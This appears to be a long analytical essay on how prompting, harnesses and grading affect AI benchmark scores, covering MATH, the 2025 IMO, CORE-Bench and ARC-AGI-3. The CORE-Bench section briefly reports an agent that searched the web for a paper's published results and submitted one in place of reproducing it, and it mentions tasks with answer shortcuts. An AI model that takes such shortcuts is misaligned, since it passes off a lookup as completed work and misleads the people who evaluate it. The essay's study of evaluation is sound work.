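None of the measurement problems checked is large enough to explain the jump. MATH has 5,000 test questions, so the margin of error is about 1.4 points. The researchers searched the web pages in the training data for 100 problems that the 62-billion-parameter Minerva had solved, and found none of them. When they changed the wording or the numbers in 20 solved problems, accuracy did not clearly drop. The grading checked only final answers, but in a sample of 100 problems only about 8% of the correct answers rested on faulty reasoning, though the share was 30% at the hardest level.

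They also measured how much ability voting leaves unused. When the 62-billion-parameter model gave 256 answers to each problem, at least one was right on 84.5% of the problems, and the researchers estimate that this figure stays above 68% after discounting lucky answers. Voting scored 43.4%. By Li and Liu's definition, which covers what a model can produce within a finite number of tries, the model could already solve many more problems than its voting score showed, but it had no way to identify which of its solutions were right.

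### Training takes over from the prompt

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 50 models on new competition problems that were unlikely to be in their training data. On a February 2025 tournament run by Harvard and MIT students, models released before September 2024 scored below 10%. Scores rose sharply with o1 and kept rising with its successors. GPT-5 later averaged 91.3% over four contests of this type, with no voting.

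Models like these write out their reasoning without being told to, so adding "Let's think step by step" helps little. The MathArena results don't isolate that effect, because newer models differ from older ones in other ways too. But on word problems, models had scored lower with a bare question than with a good prompt mainly because they didn't write out their reasoning, and training closed that gap. Lewkowycz and colleagues saw a similar effect on a small scale in 2022, when fine-tuning on MATH's own problems improved PaLM but not Minerva, which had already learned from better data.

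Better elicitation could still produce large gains on some tests after reasoning training. In 2025, an elaborate harness could multiply a model's score on problems that require a full proof.

### Public models at the 2025 Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the world mathematics championship for school students. It has six problems worth seven points each. Contestants must write proofs, so there is no short answer to vote on. In July 2025, 67 of the 630 contestants won gold, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025).

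Balunovic and colleagues gave the problems to public models. Each model wrote 32 proofs of every problem and then judged them against each other in a knockout tournament. Two human graders marked the winning proof, and the researchers repeated the procedure four times. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's best public model, averaged 13.3 points out of 42 (just under 32%), below the 19 needed for a bronze medal. One grader who looked through some of the discarded proofs guessed that the models would have scored below 10% without the tournament.

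Selection can only help if one of the 32 proofs is good. Two researchers, Huang and Yang, built a harness that also repairs proofs, and ran it with the same Gemini 2.5 Pro. It works as follows:

1. The model writes a complete proof.
2. It gets a second allowance of reasoning and improves its draft.
3. A new prompt tells the same model to act as a strict examiner. It goes through the proof step by step and sorts the faults into critical errors, which break the argument, and justification gaps, where a claim may be true but the proof doesn't establish it. After a gap, it assumes the claim and continues checking.
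4. The model reviews this list of faults, since the examiner may be mistaken.
5. It corrects the proof and returns to step 3.
6. The process ends when a proof has passed repeated checks, or when the faults persist for too long.

Repeated checks can make even an unreliable examiner useful. Suppose a proof is right with probability $p$, and the examiner passes right proofs with probability $a$ and wrong ones with probability $b$. If the checks are independent, the odds that a proof is right after it has passed $m$ of them are

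$$\frac{p}{1-p}\left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^m$$

With $p=5\%$, $a=90\%$ and $b=30\%$, a proof that passes five independent checks is right 93% of the time. Checks by one model are not independent, since it can miss the same error every time, so the true figure would be lower. The repairs also help, because they give the model a better proof to check in each round.

The loop produced proofs of problems 1 to 5. OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced the same number of solved problems that month, each with a model that the public couldn't use:

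| System | Model | Result | Graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathArena's best of 32 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3 of 42 points | Two independent judges |
| Huang and Yang's loop | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Five of six problems | Huang and Yang |
| OpenAI | Experimental reasoning model | Five of six problems | Three former IMO medallists |
| Google DeepMind | Advanced Gemini Deep Think | Five of six problems, 35 points | IMO coordinators |

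OpenAI tested its model outside the competition. According to its announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, with no tools or internet access. Under an official arrangement with Google DeepMind, IMO coordinators marked its model's proofs by the same criteria as students' proofs (Google DeepMind, 2025). The company's systems had scored 28 points a year earlier, partly by working in specialist formal languages.

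### Whether the ability was already there

Taken at face value, the table shows that a public model could already do what two laboratories announced as a breakthrough. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues something similar. Its author had written in March 2025 that available models seemed to have most of what they needed to solve hard Olympiad problems, and so saw Deep Think's later results as latent potential finally being realised.

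The loop's first results were weaker evidence for this than they looked. Huang and Yang had told the model to try induction on problem 1 and analytic geometry on problem 2. Of the five problems the loop solved, these were the two on which Gemini had scored lowest in MathArena's test, averaging 1.0 and 0.0 points. Choosing a method is a large part of solving an Olympiad problem, so the hints may account for some of the improvement. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* quotes a reader who complained that the pair had added many steps and published few details about them. The reply was that the prompts were very general and would work with other models.

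Huang and Yang later provided evidence for this. They removed the hints, changed nothing else, and got proofs for both problems using more compute. They then ran the loop with Grok 4 and GPT-5, which also solved problems 1 to 5. All three models failed on problem 6.

A better test came from a contest held after the loop's designers had published their code. The MathArena team ran the loop with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition, an undergraduate contest that also requires proofs. It scored 94.5%, which would have placed third among the 434 human contestants. Without the loop, the model scored 57.7%, which would have placed 92nd. This result avoids most of the objections to the first one because other people ran the code, on problems its designers couldn't have seen.

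The loop contains no solutions and carries over to new problems and other models, so it meets both conditions for elicitation set out earlier. Gemini 2.5 Pro could almost certainly prove most of these theorems when Google released it, months before the Olympiad, but it is less clear how reliably. MathArena averaged four complete runs, whereas the loop's Olympiad result rests on one accepted proof per problem. Without a count of failed runs, we can't tell how often the loop would solve five problems. The loop also had no time limit equivalent to the four-and-a-half-hour sessions, and it may have used far more computing power than the 32 proofs required. A same-harness check would hold the budget constant as well as the model.

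The laboratories' systems may still be stronger than Gemini 2.5 Pro with a loop around it, because a score of five out of six is very coarse. Every system in the table failed Problem 6, so any system that could solve the other five would have got the same score, however much stronger it was. Google's result did involve some elicitation, since the company gave Deep Think general advice on Olympiad problems and a collection of good solutions to draw on. But on the harder proof problems in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, a Google benchmark, the gold-level Deep Think scored 65.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro on its own scored 17.6%. The loop would have to close that 48-point gap before one could attribute Google's result to elicitation alone.

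AI mathematics has since moved from contest problems to open research questions.

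## CORE-Bench in 2025: one model run by two different programs

In late November 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether an AI agent can reproduce the results of published papers. That was nine points below the record. About a week later the same model scored 78% under a different harness, and corrections to the grading raised the score to 95%.

### Reproducing a paper

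Many scientists publish the code and data behind a paper, but people who run the code often can't get the same results. The right versions of the software may be hard to find, or the instructions may leave out a step. In *CORE-Bench*, Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark from 90 papers whose code they had managed to run. They used 45 for developing agents and kept the other 45 for testing.

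In the Hard version, the agent receives the code, the data and a README file. It has to install the necessary software, work out which command to run, and find particular results in the output, such as a neural network's accuracy or a correlation shown in a plot. Each task has one to eight questions, and the agent gets credit only if it answers all of them correctly.

Some programs give slightly different numbers each time. Siegel and colleagues therefore ran each paper's code three times and accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval, the range that should contain the result of a further run 95% of the time. For three runs with mean $\bar x$ and standard deviation $s$, the standard formula is

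$$\bar x\pm4.30\,s\sqrt{1+\tfrac13}$$

They also built a harness, CORE-Agent, by adapting the general-purpose AutoGPT. After studying its failures on the development papers, they added an automatic check on the format of the answers and hints such as a reminder to install the required packages before running anything. These changes took a few days and raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 6.7% to 21.5%, the best result at launch. Siegel and colleagues expected stronger models to need less such help.

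### Harness and grading

CORE-Bench Hard later became part of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) explain in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that earlier scores for different models had seldom come from the same harness. The leaderboard team rebuilt CORE-Agent so it could run models from any developer. Its best score was 51.1%, with Claude Opus 4.1.

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, then ran Opus 4.5 in a harness built on Claude Code, Anthropic's own program for software work. The leaderboard team checked the results and announced them in December 2025 in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*:

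| Opus 4.5 | Tasks solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | 19 of 45 | 42.2% |
| Claude Code | 35 of 45 | 77.8% |
| Claude Code, regraded by hand | 42 of 44 | 95.5% |

On these figures, the harness accounts for 36 of the 53 points and the grading for 18 (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding). Each score comes from a single run, but the gap between the harnesses is more than three standard errors, so luck is unlikely to explain it.

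Most of the grading faults came from the prediction intervals and from ambiguous questions. When three runs give identical results, $s$ is zero and the interval shrinks to a single number, so the grader rejected answers that differed only by a rounding error. The team also removed a task that needed data from a dead web address. These faults had attracted little attention while the best agents were solving about a fifth of the tasks.

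The faults may have lowered CORE-Agent's score too, but the leaderboard gives no corrected score for that run. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues later found 15 faulty tasks in the original benchmark (*Life After Benchmark Saturation*, 2026). Their repaired version, CORE-Bench v1.1, keeps 29 of the original tasks and adds ten. On this version, Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% under CORE-Agent and 89.7% under Claude Code, a difference of only three tasks, which could easily be chance.

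The harness effect for this model was therefore probably much smaller than the 36 points reported in 2025. If each of the 15 faults had made CORE-Agent fail a different task, fixing them would have raised its original score from 42% to 76%. The change of tasks and luck in single runs could account for the rest.

Nadgir and colleagues also found 20 tasks with shortcuts, such as answers in files that came with the code. The December regrading checked for correct answers that the grader had rejected, but not for successes reached by a shortcut, so the 95% may be slightly too high.

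### Older models in the new harness

Carlini ran three other models in Claude Code, which provides a partial backfill check. *CORE-Bench Hard*, the official leaderboard, gives these scores under the original grading:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% | −8.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.3% | 46.7% | +13.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.4% | 62.2% | +17.8 |
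| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% | +35.6 |

Before any regrading, the record rose by 26.7 points, from Opus 4.1 in CORE-Agent to Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. The rise depended on changing both the model and the harness, since changing either one alone would have lowered the score by 8.9 points.

Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released two months before Opus 4.5, could have set a record of 62% in Claude Code. So about 11 points of the jump could have come two months earlier, and the other 16 required Opus 4.5. The smaller differences in the table are uncertain, since the margin of error on a difference between two 45-task scores is about 20 points.

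All four models are Anthropic's, but the later results on v1.1 include an older OpenAI model, GPT-5, from August 2025. GPT-5 had scored 26.7% in CORE-Agent on the original benchmark. In Codex CLI, OpenAI's counterpart to Claude Code, it scored 84.6% on v1.1, two tasks behind Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. It also solved 17 of 19 further tasks, mostly in physics and engineering, which the original benchmark didn't cover. Training on the original tasks is therefore unlikely to explain its score on v1.1.

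A model released three months before Opus 4.5 therefore probably already had much of the ability shown in the December record. But Nadgir and colleagues used a newer version of Codex CLI, so someone trying this in August 2025 might have scored lower.

### What the harness changed

The leaderboard team suggested two reasons for Opus 4.5's gain. Anthropic might have tuned its newer models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, might get in the way of stronger ones. The results on v1.1 fit neither explanation well:

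| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Developer's own harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 82.1% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82.1% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 84.6% | 94.9% |

OpenCode is an open-source harness for programming. Opus 4.6 is newer than Opus 4.5, yet it solved every task with the old CORE-Agent and did slightly worse with Claude Code. GPT-5.4 solved 17 more tasks with Codex CLI than with CORE-Agent.

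The logs help explain the gap. In CORE-Agent, GPT-5.4 read its answer from a picture of a graph in 56% of runs, compared with 1% in Codex CLI. Across all models, reading a graph worked 93% of the time after the paper's code had run properly, but only about half the time when the agent resorted to it after abandoning the code.

Agents also succeeded more often when they repaired the original code (95%) than when they rewrote it (68%). The gap was just as large on the 26 tasks where Nadgir and colleagues saw both approaches, which suggests it didn't arise simply because agents rewrote code more often on harder tasks. Agents repaired the code directly 82% of the time in Codex CLI and 49% of the time in CORE-Agent.

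The effect of faults in the CORE-Agent harness depended on the model. In one task, the harness's links to the data pointed to a folder that didn't exist. GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's results and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. When Opus 4.6 ran into a similar fault in CORE-Agent, it replaced the links and got the right answer.

Opus 4.5 got the same score in CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but the two runs had different results on 12 of the 39 tasks. Opus 4.5 solved each task in at least one harness, and so did GPT-5.4. Getting that combined perfect score in practice would require knowing which harness to trust for each task. Several runs in one harness would also together solve more tasks than a single run.

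### Harnesses and models across the leaderboard

Gundlach and colleagues also found large differences in cost across the whole Holistic Agent Leaderboard. In the strongest cases, a specialised harness matched the accuracy of the leaderboard's general harness at about a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that the price of a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so switching harnesses in these cases cuts costs by as much as roughly two years of progress.

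Their finding that the harness predicts scores better than the model does came from a regression of this form, where $y$ is the score:

$$\log\frac{y}{1-y}=a_{\text{benchmark}}+b\log(\text{cost})+\text{(model or harness)}+\text{error}$$

The benchmark term accounts for some tests being harder than others. With only benchmark and cost as predictors, the adjusted $R^2$ was 0.519, so they explained about half of the variation after adjusting for the number of terms.

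The overlap between harnesses and benchmarks favours the harnesses in this comparison. The regression could fit a different harness effect for almost every benchmark, but only one effect for each model across all benchmarks. If a model is good at programming and bad at using websites, its estimated effect reflects only the average of the two.

The result also depends on the baseline, which was a general harness. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that a baseline without tools would have made the other harnesses look far better. The general harness may already be weak. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 scored 46% in a specialised harness and 12% in the general one, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026).

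*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion. It estimated average effects across a different collection of benchmarks, without adjusting for cost. The best and worst models differed by 45 points, and the best and worst harnesses by 9. But averaging over models can hide large harness effects, because a harness that adds 20 points to one model and takes 20 from another has an average effect of zero.

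### Similar pass rates at different costs

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran a more controlled experiment. They tested two models in three open-source harnesses on the same 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a set of command-line jobs such as repairing software or recovering files:

| Harness | Qwen 3.6 Plus | MiniMax M2.5 | Tokens per solved task (Qwen) | Tokens per solved task (MiniMax) |
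|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,000 | 37,000 |
| OpenHands | 50% | 46% | 841,000 | 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,148,000 | 1,547,000 |

Changing the harness moved the pass rate by at most 8 points, but tokens per solved task differed by a factor of about 40. With only 50 tasks, the 95% interval for the 8-point gap runs from 0 to 18 points, so the experiment doesn't rule out a fairly large effect on accuracy.

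The 40-fold figure should also be treated with caution. Goose's total for Qwen averages about 750 tokens per turn, compared with about 26,000 for OpenCode. A model normally rereads its instructions and the task history at every turn, so 750 is suspiciously low. Goose may count only part of what the model processes, and Vats and Golev mention differences in token accounting as one likely cause of the gap. They collected the totals for OpenHands and OpenCode in the same way, and those differ only by a factor of 1.4 to 1.8.

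Even if the 40-fold difference is real, it is compatible with Gundlach and colleagues' result. Their regression measures accuracy at a given cost, so a harness that solves the same tasks for a fortieth of the price counts as far better. Vats and Golev's pass rates don't account for cost.

The harnesses also differed less in the controlled experiment. All three were established programming tools, and Vats and Golev gave them nearly identical instructions, including the same guides to debugging and testing. The tasks mostly needed a command line, which every harness supplied. On CORE-Bench, agents also had to find and interpret figures, so the harness could affect a model's performance in more ways.

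### Why a shared harness can favour some models

Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of one factor depends on another. *MedicalHarness* (2026) separates it from the average effects of models and harnesses. In that scheme, the score of model $m$ in harness $h$ is

$$y_{mh}=\mu+\alpha_m+\beta_h+\gamma_{mh}+\varepsilon$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_m$ the model's average advantage, $\beta_h$ the harness's average advantage, $\gamma_{mh}$ the interaction and $\varepsilon$ the luck of a particular run.

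For the CORE-Agent and OpenCode scores on v1.1, this method attributes 43% of the variation to the model, 3% to the harness and 54% to the interaction between them. The interaction figure includes luck, because there is only one run per combination, and the models' reasoning settings also varied. Still, its size shows why it can be unclear whether the harness or the model explains a difference in scores. *MedicalHarness* counts the interaction as part of the harness's share, which would be 57% here. Adding it to the model's share instead would give the model 97%.

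Running both models in the same harness is also a weaker check when the interaction between model and harness is large. In CORE-Agent, Opus 4.6 solves twice as many tasks as GPT-5.4, but in OpenCode, GPT-5.4 is one task ahead. Kapoor and colleagues had seen a milder case on a web-browsing benchmark, where Claude models did better in one harness and OpenAI's in another.

Newer models still show this effect. On 85 engineering tasks in *PLE* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored 47% to 51% across seven harnesses, while Gemini 4 Argon scored 31% to 43%. Opus 5.5 led in all seven, by 7 to 19 points. In *AutoOntologyBench* (2026), a test of organising specialist knowledge, the harness even changed which model led, with GPT-6 Sol overtaking Opus 5.5 in Codex CLI.

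Models don't reliably do best in their own developer's harness, although that last result might suggest they do. In *PLE*, Gemini 4 Argon scored slightly higher in Claude Code than in Google's Antigravity, while Claude Opus 5 scored higher in Antigravity.

Better models don't always depend less on the harness either. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) predicted that they would, then tested five models in three harnesses. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's score varied the most across harnesses, by 28 points when Starace excluded runs affected by a software fault and by 14 when those runs counted as failures. GPT-5.5's score varied by only 6. Part of Opus 4.7's gap may come from the tools, since the simplest harness searched the web differently.

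Giving each model its best harness would avoid handicapping any of them, but it brings back the problem of choosing the best of many tries. On a 45-task test, if a model has a true score of 50% in each of seven harnesses, luck alone would put its best result about 10 points too high on average, or about 5 if the errors across harnesses have a correlation of 0.75. Developers can avoid this bias by using CORE-Bench's 45 development papers to choose the harness, then running only that harness on the test papers.

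## ARC-AGI-3 in 2026: from under 1% to 99.9% in under six months

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, when the best model scored 0.5%. On 2 September it published a score of 99.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The rise came from a series of new models, a change of harness, and a scoring rule that turns modest improvements in performance into large increases in score.

### The games and the score

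An ARC-AGI-3 game appears as a 64-by-64 grid of cells in 16 colours. The player can press up to five keys, undo the last move or click on a cell, and the picture changes only in response. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which black pieces move together with their reflections in a mirror line. The player has to discover that the aim is to cover all the yellow targets. The third level adds a mirror line that can also move.

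Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize considered it for the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level. The benchmark has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models and 55 fully private ones for a competition. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the private games are much harder than the public ones and use mostly different mechanics, but ARC Prize's testing policy describes the public games as harder. The scores support the paper, since Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 all did better on the public games. Comparing one system's public score with another's semi-private score therefore tends to make the first system look better than it is.

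The score for a level depends on how many actions the model needed. ARC Prize takes roughly the median number of actions, $h$, among the people who completed the level. If the model needed $a$ actions, its level score is

$$S=\min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

If a person needs 10 actions and a model needs 100, the model gets 1%. Needing twice as many actions as a person gives 25%, and needing a quarter more gives 64%. (The formula printed in the paper squares the cap as well, which would allow 132%, but the accompanying text puts the maximum at 115%.)

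Later levels count for more. In a game with $n$ levels of which the model completes the first $k$, the game score is

$$E=\min\left(\frac{1+2+\dots+k}{1+2+\dots+n},\ \frac{1\,S_1+2\,S_2+\dots+k\,S_k}{1+2+\dots+n}\right)$$

The fraction on the left stops a model from making up for unfinished levels by using very few actions on easy ones. Suppose a game has five levels and a person needs 20 actions on each. A model finishes the first four in 20, 25, 40 and 50 actions and never solves the fifth. Its level scores are 100%, 64%, 25% and 16%, and its game score is 3.67/15, or 24%. It would have scored 67% if it had played those four levels as efficiently as a person.

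The benchmark score is the average over all the games. A model would score 0.5% on the semi-private set by clearing the first level at human pace in about four of the 55 games and nothing else. A score of 100% is well above ordinary human play, because the baseline comes only from people who completed the level. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

This rule makes progress look sudden, much as all-or-nothing scoring does. A player has to clear each level to reach the next, and the last levels carry the most weight. If a model playing at human pace has a 50% chance of clearing each level it reaches, it averages 12% on a five-level game. At 80% it averages 46%, and at 95% it averages 83%. Squaring the efficiency makes scores rise even more steeply as models improve.

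### The record on the semi-private games

The table gives the official record by date. Its last column converts each rise to log-odds, the scale Erdil and Sevilla used to measure improvements. The conversion only roughly allows for the score's floor and ceiling, because an efficiency score is not quite a share of right answers.

| 2026 | Model | Semi-private score | Rise in points | Rise in log-odds |
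|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | | |
| Spring | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 6.3 | 1.7 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 22.4 | 1.6 |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% | 32.5 | 1.4 |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's settings | 99.9% | 37.2 | 6.4 |

The starting score comes from the April revision of the launch paper, and the 1.5% comes from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, also from that spring, scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The record has since reached 100.00%, which ARC Prize's *Results* lists for GPT-6.2 on 17 November.

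Each rise is larger than the one before in percentage points, but in log-odds the four rises in the standard harness are all between 1.1 and 1.7. Astra's rise is slightly smaller than Opus 5's on the log-odds scale and took 40 days, compared with 15 for Opus 5. So the record in that harness climbed very steeply from spring to September, but Astra didn't break the trend. Only the change of harness stands out on both scales.

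The earliest scores in the table aren't strictly comparable with the rest, because ARC Prize changed its system prompt around the time of Opus 4.8, after noticing that GPT and Gemini models responded to the old one differently from other models. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives a score only at the High reasoning setting, because the testing window was short, and Opus 5 might have scored higher at Max.

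A more important gap in the official results is the missing ARC-AGI-3 score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which is listed under 9 June. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize said in July that the Fable models reached around 20%. If that score belongs to Fable 5 on the semi-private games, a model could already score around 20% a month before Sol set its record of 7.8%. Opus 5's quadrupling of the record would then partly reflect which scores were listed.

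### What the standard harness discarded

OpenAI found Sol's result puzzling because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and beaten Pokémon FireRed. Two of its researchers, Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders, looked through the recorded games and traced much of the poor result to how the harness handled the model's memory.

A reasoning model generates private reasoning before each move, often at length, and then writes a short visible reply that contains the move. ARC Prize's standard harness included the earlier screens and visible replies in each new request, but not the private reasoning. The model therefore had a record of its moves and any brief notes in its replies, but not the plans behind them, and had to work out the game again on every move.

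The harness also dropped the oldest turns once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold about 40 grids at most. People needed about 50 actions for the sixth level of one public game, and an action can produce several grids if it sets off an animation.

Bigio and Sanders turned on two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. The other, called compaction, has the model summarise a conversation that has grown too long and continue from the summary. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, a gain of 1.4 in log-odds, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. The model's weights were unchanged, and neither setting contains information about the games.

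OpenAI reported only the combined effect of the two settings. *When the harness decides success* (Lencevicius, 2026) tested memory loss separately in an artificial task. A model saw a fact early on, did some routine work, and later had to pick that fact from ten options. With the full history, it was right in all 200 attempts. When the harness dropped the old turns, the model was still right every time if it could look the fact up again, but if it couldn't, it was right 15 times out of 200, about what guessing would give. A second company's model showed the same contrast.

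ARC-AGI-3 seems close to the bad case. A player learns the rules by experimenting, and a rule learned on an early level may not be visible on a later screen.

Lencevicius then changed the ARC-AGI-3 harness one piece at a time, running Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four of the public games:

| Reasoning the model gets back | Old turns | Prompt invites notes | Average score, four public games |
|---|---|---|---|
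| Visible replies only | Dropped | Yes | 9.2% |
| Visible replies only | Summarised | Yes | 63.1% |
| Visible replies only | Summarised | No | 36.3% |
| Private reasoning too | Summarised | No | 71.8% |

Summarising alone closed 54 points of the 63-point gap between the standard harness and the provider's own. On one game it raised the score from 5% to 100%. Lencevicius then removed the sentence inviting the model to take notes, which lowered the score by 27 points. Retaining the private reasoning after that change added 36 points. Notes and retained reasoning probably help in some of the same ways. Lencevicius never tested the two together, so the benefit of retained reasoning for a model that also takes good notes is unknown.

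These figures are uncertain because each rests on one run per game, and two runs of one game in the standard harness scored 58% and 18%. If Lencevicius had counted a different run of that game in the third row, the gain from retained reasoning would have been 22 points instead of 36. The four games also come from a group that Lencevicius chose because the harness was known to matter there. Still, a rise from 9% to 63% with no private reasoning is unlikely to be luck, and it suggests that the cut-off caused much of the low score on these games.

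The finding also casts doubt on an earlier diagnosis. In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reviewed 160 recorded games and attributed the failures to the models. GPT-5.5 would name the right idea and then reopen the question, comparing the game to Tetris, then Frogger, then Pong. A player that forgot its own reasoning after every move might behave roughly this way. Forgetting explains Opus 4.7's failures less well, because that model tended to settle on a wrong theory and stick to it. By its sixth step in one game, before the harness had cut anything off, it had seen that one key rotated a bucket and another dipped it in paint, but it never combined the two.

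### Astra in both harnesses

When ARC Prize tested Astra, it used its standard harness and also one it calls the Provider Adapter, which switches on the context features that a model's developer designed. For Astra those are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize ran six levels of reasoning effort in each, all on the semi-private games:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
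|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | 3.7 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | 3.7 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | 6.7 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | 4.6 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | 5.4 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | 4.0 |

The effort setting hardly affects the score with the Provider Adapter, but changes it by up to 45 points in the standard harness. Thinking longer presumably helps a model that has to rebuild its understanding on every move much more than one that retains its earlier conclusions. The Adapter runs also cost less, at $17,000 to $23,000 each, compared with $26,000 to $50,000 in the standard harness. ARC Prize found that Astra used 49% fewer tokens with the Adapter on the cases it solved in both harnesses.

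Oddly, Astra did twice as well in the standard harness with reasoning switched off as it did at the low reasoning setting. This may be because a model without private reasoning has to do its thinking in the visible reply, which the standard harness keeps. At the low setting, some of that thinking moves into the private reasoning, which the harness discards.

Chance is unlikely to explain the gaps in the table, although ARC Prize runs each test only once. Lencevicius's two runs of the same game differed by 40 points, which suggests a standard deviation of about 28 points for a single game. Averaging over 55 games reduces that to about 4 points per score, or about 5 for the difference between two scores. This estimate is crude because it comes from one pair of runs, but the smallest gap in the table is seven times as large.

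Choosing the best run also makes little difference here in percentage points. The 99.9% is the highest of six Adapter runs that average 98.3%, so choosing it added 1.6 points. The effect is much larger in log-odds. The 1.3 points between 98.6% and 99.9% are a difference of 2.7 in log-odds, nearly as much as the whole improvement from Sol to Astra in the standard harness. A few wasted actions can change the log-odds a lot when scores are close to 100%, so the figures at Max effort are a safer basis for dividing up the jump.

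### Dividing the jump between model and harness

Many reports of Astra's launch compare its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores come from different harnesses, and admits to having made the same mistake. On the same harness, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, a gap of 55 points, or 3.0 in log-odds. Astra is therefore a much better model at these games, even with a poor memory.

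Moving Astra to the Provider Adapter then adds 36 points, or 3.7 in log-odds. So the model change accounts for 60% of the jump in points but 44% in log-odds. Both shares depend on counting the model change before the harness change. Reversing the order would require a score for Sol in the Provider Adapter on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize's results don't include.

OpenAI's test on the public games allows a guess. If the two settings had added the same 1.4 in log-odds on the semi-private games, Sol would have scored about 25%:

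| Semi-private games, Max effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | about 25% (estimate) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 98.6% |

On that assumption, changing only the model adds 55 points and changing only the harness adds 18. The remaining 18 appear only when both change. In log-odds, the three parts are 3.0, 1.4 and 2.3. Astra would have gained more than Sol from the same settings on either scale, perhaps because its reasoning was more useful to keep.

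But if the harness settings had raised Sol's log-odds as much as they raised Astra's, Sol would have scored 78%. The model alone would still add 55 points and the settings alone would add 70, for a total of 125 points, when the actual jump was 91. The two gains would add up exactly in log-odds, but they overlap by 34 points because either change alone would have covered much of the distance to 100%.

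The harness alone could therefore add between about 18 and about 70 points, depending on the missing score. Astra's 55-point gain over Sol in the standard harness is the same whatever that score is.

### Older models on the public games

The public games have no such gap in the data, because researchers have run several older models on them in richer harnesses.

Han and colleagues built VISTA, a harness that shows the model pictures of the game, stores every picture, and lets the model call up and enlarge any of them later. The model also keeps two files of notes. In VISTA, Opus 5 scored 100% on the public games and Sol scored 99%. Han and colleagues added the parts to the official harness one by one and tested Sol each time:

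| Harness for GPT-5.6 Sol | Score on the public games |
|---|---|
| Official harness, with grids as text | 13.3% |
| Pictures instead of text | 47.3% |
| More time and more actions allowed | 51.7% |
| Continuous conversation with summaries | 65.8% |
| Two files of notes | 70.1% |
| Stored pictures that the model can inspect | 94.1% |
| Exact pixel values | 99.0% |

The value of pictures depended on what else the harness offered. They appear to account for the largest gain of any part, at 34 points, but when Han and colleagues replaced them with text in the finished harness, Sol did about as well as before, using more tokens. Pictures may have helped early on partly by saving memory, since a text grid takes about 4,000 tokens and a picture about 300.

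Other harnesses also scored at or near 100%, using different methods. NVIDIA adapted AVO, an agent it had built to speed up code on graphics chips. With AVO and text-only input, Opus 5 completed all 183 public levels and scored 100%. NVIDIA warns against attributing the gap between 30% and 100% to AVO. The two scores also come from different sets of games, since the 30% was measured on the semi-private set. Han and colleagues calculate from ARC Prize's per-game results that Opus 5 scored 40.7% on the public games in the official harness.

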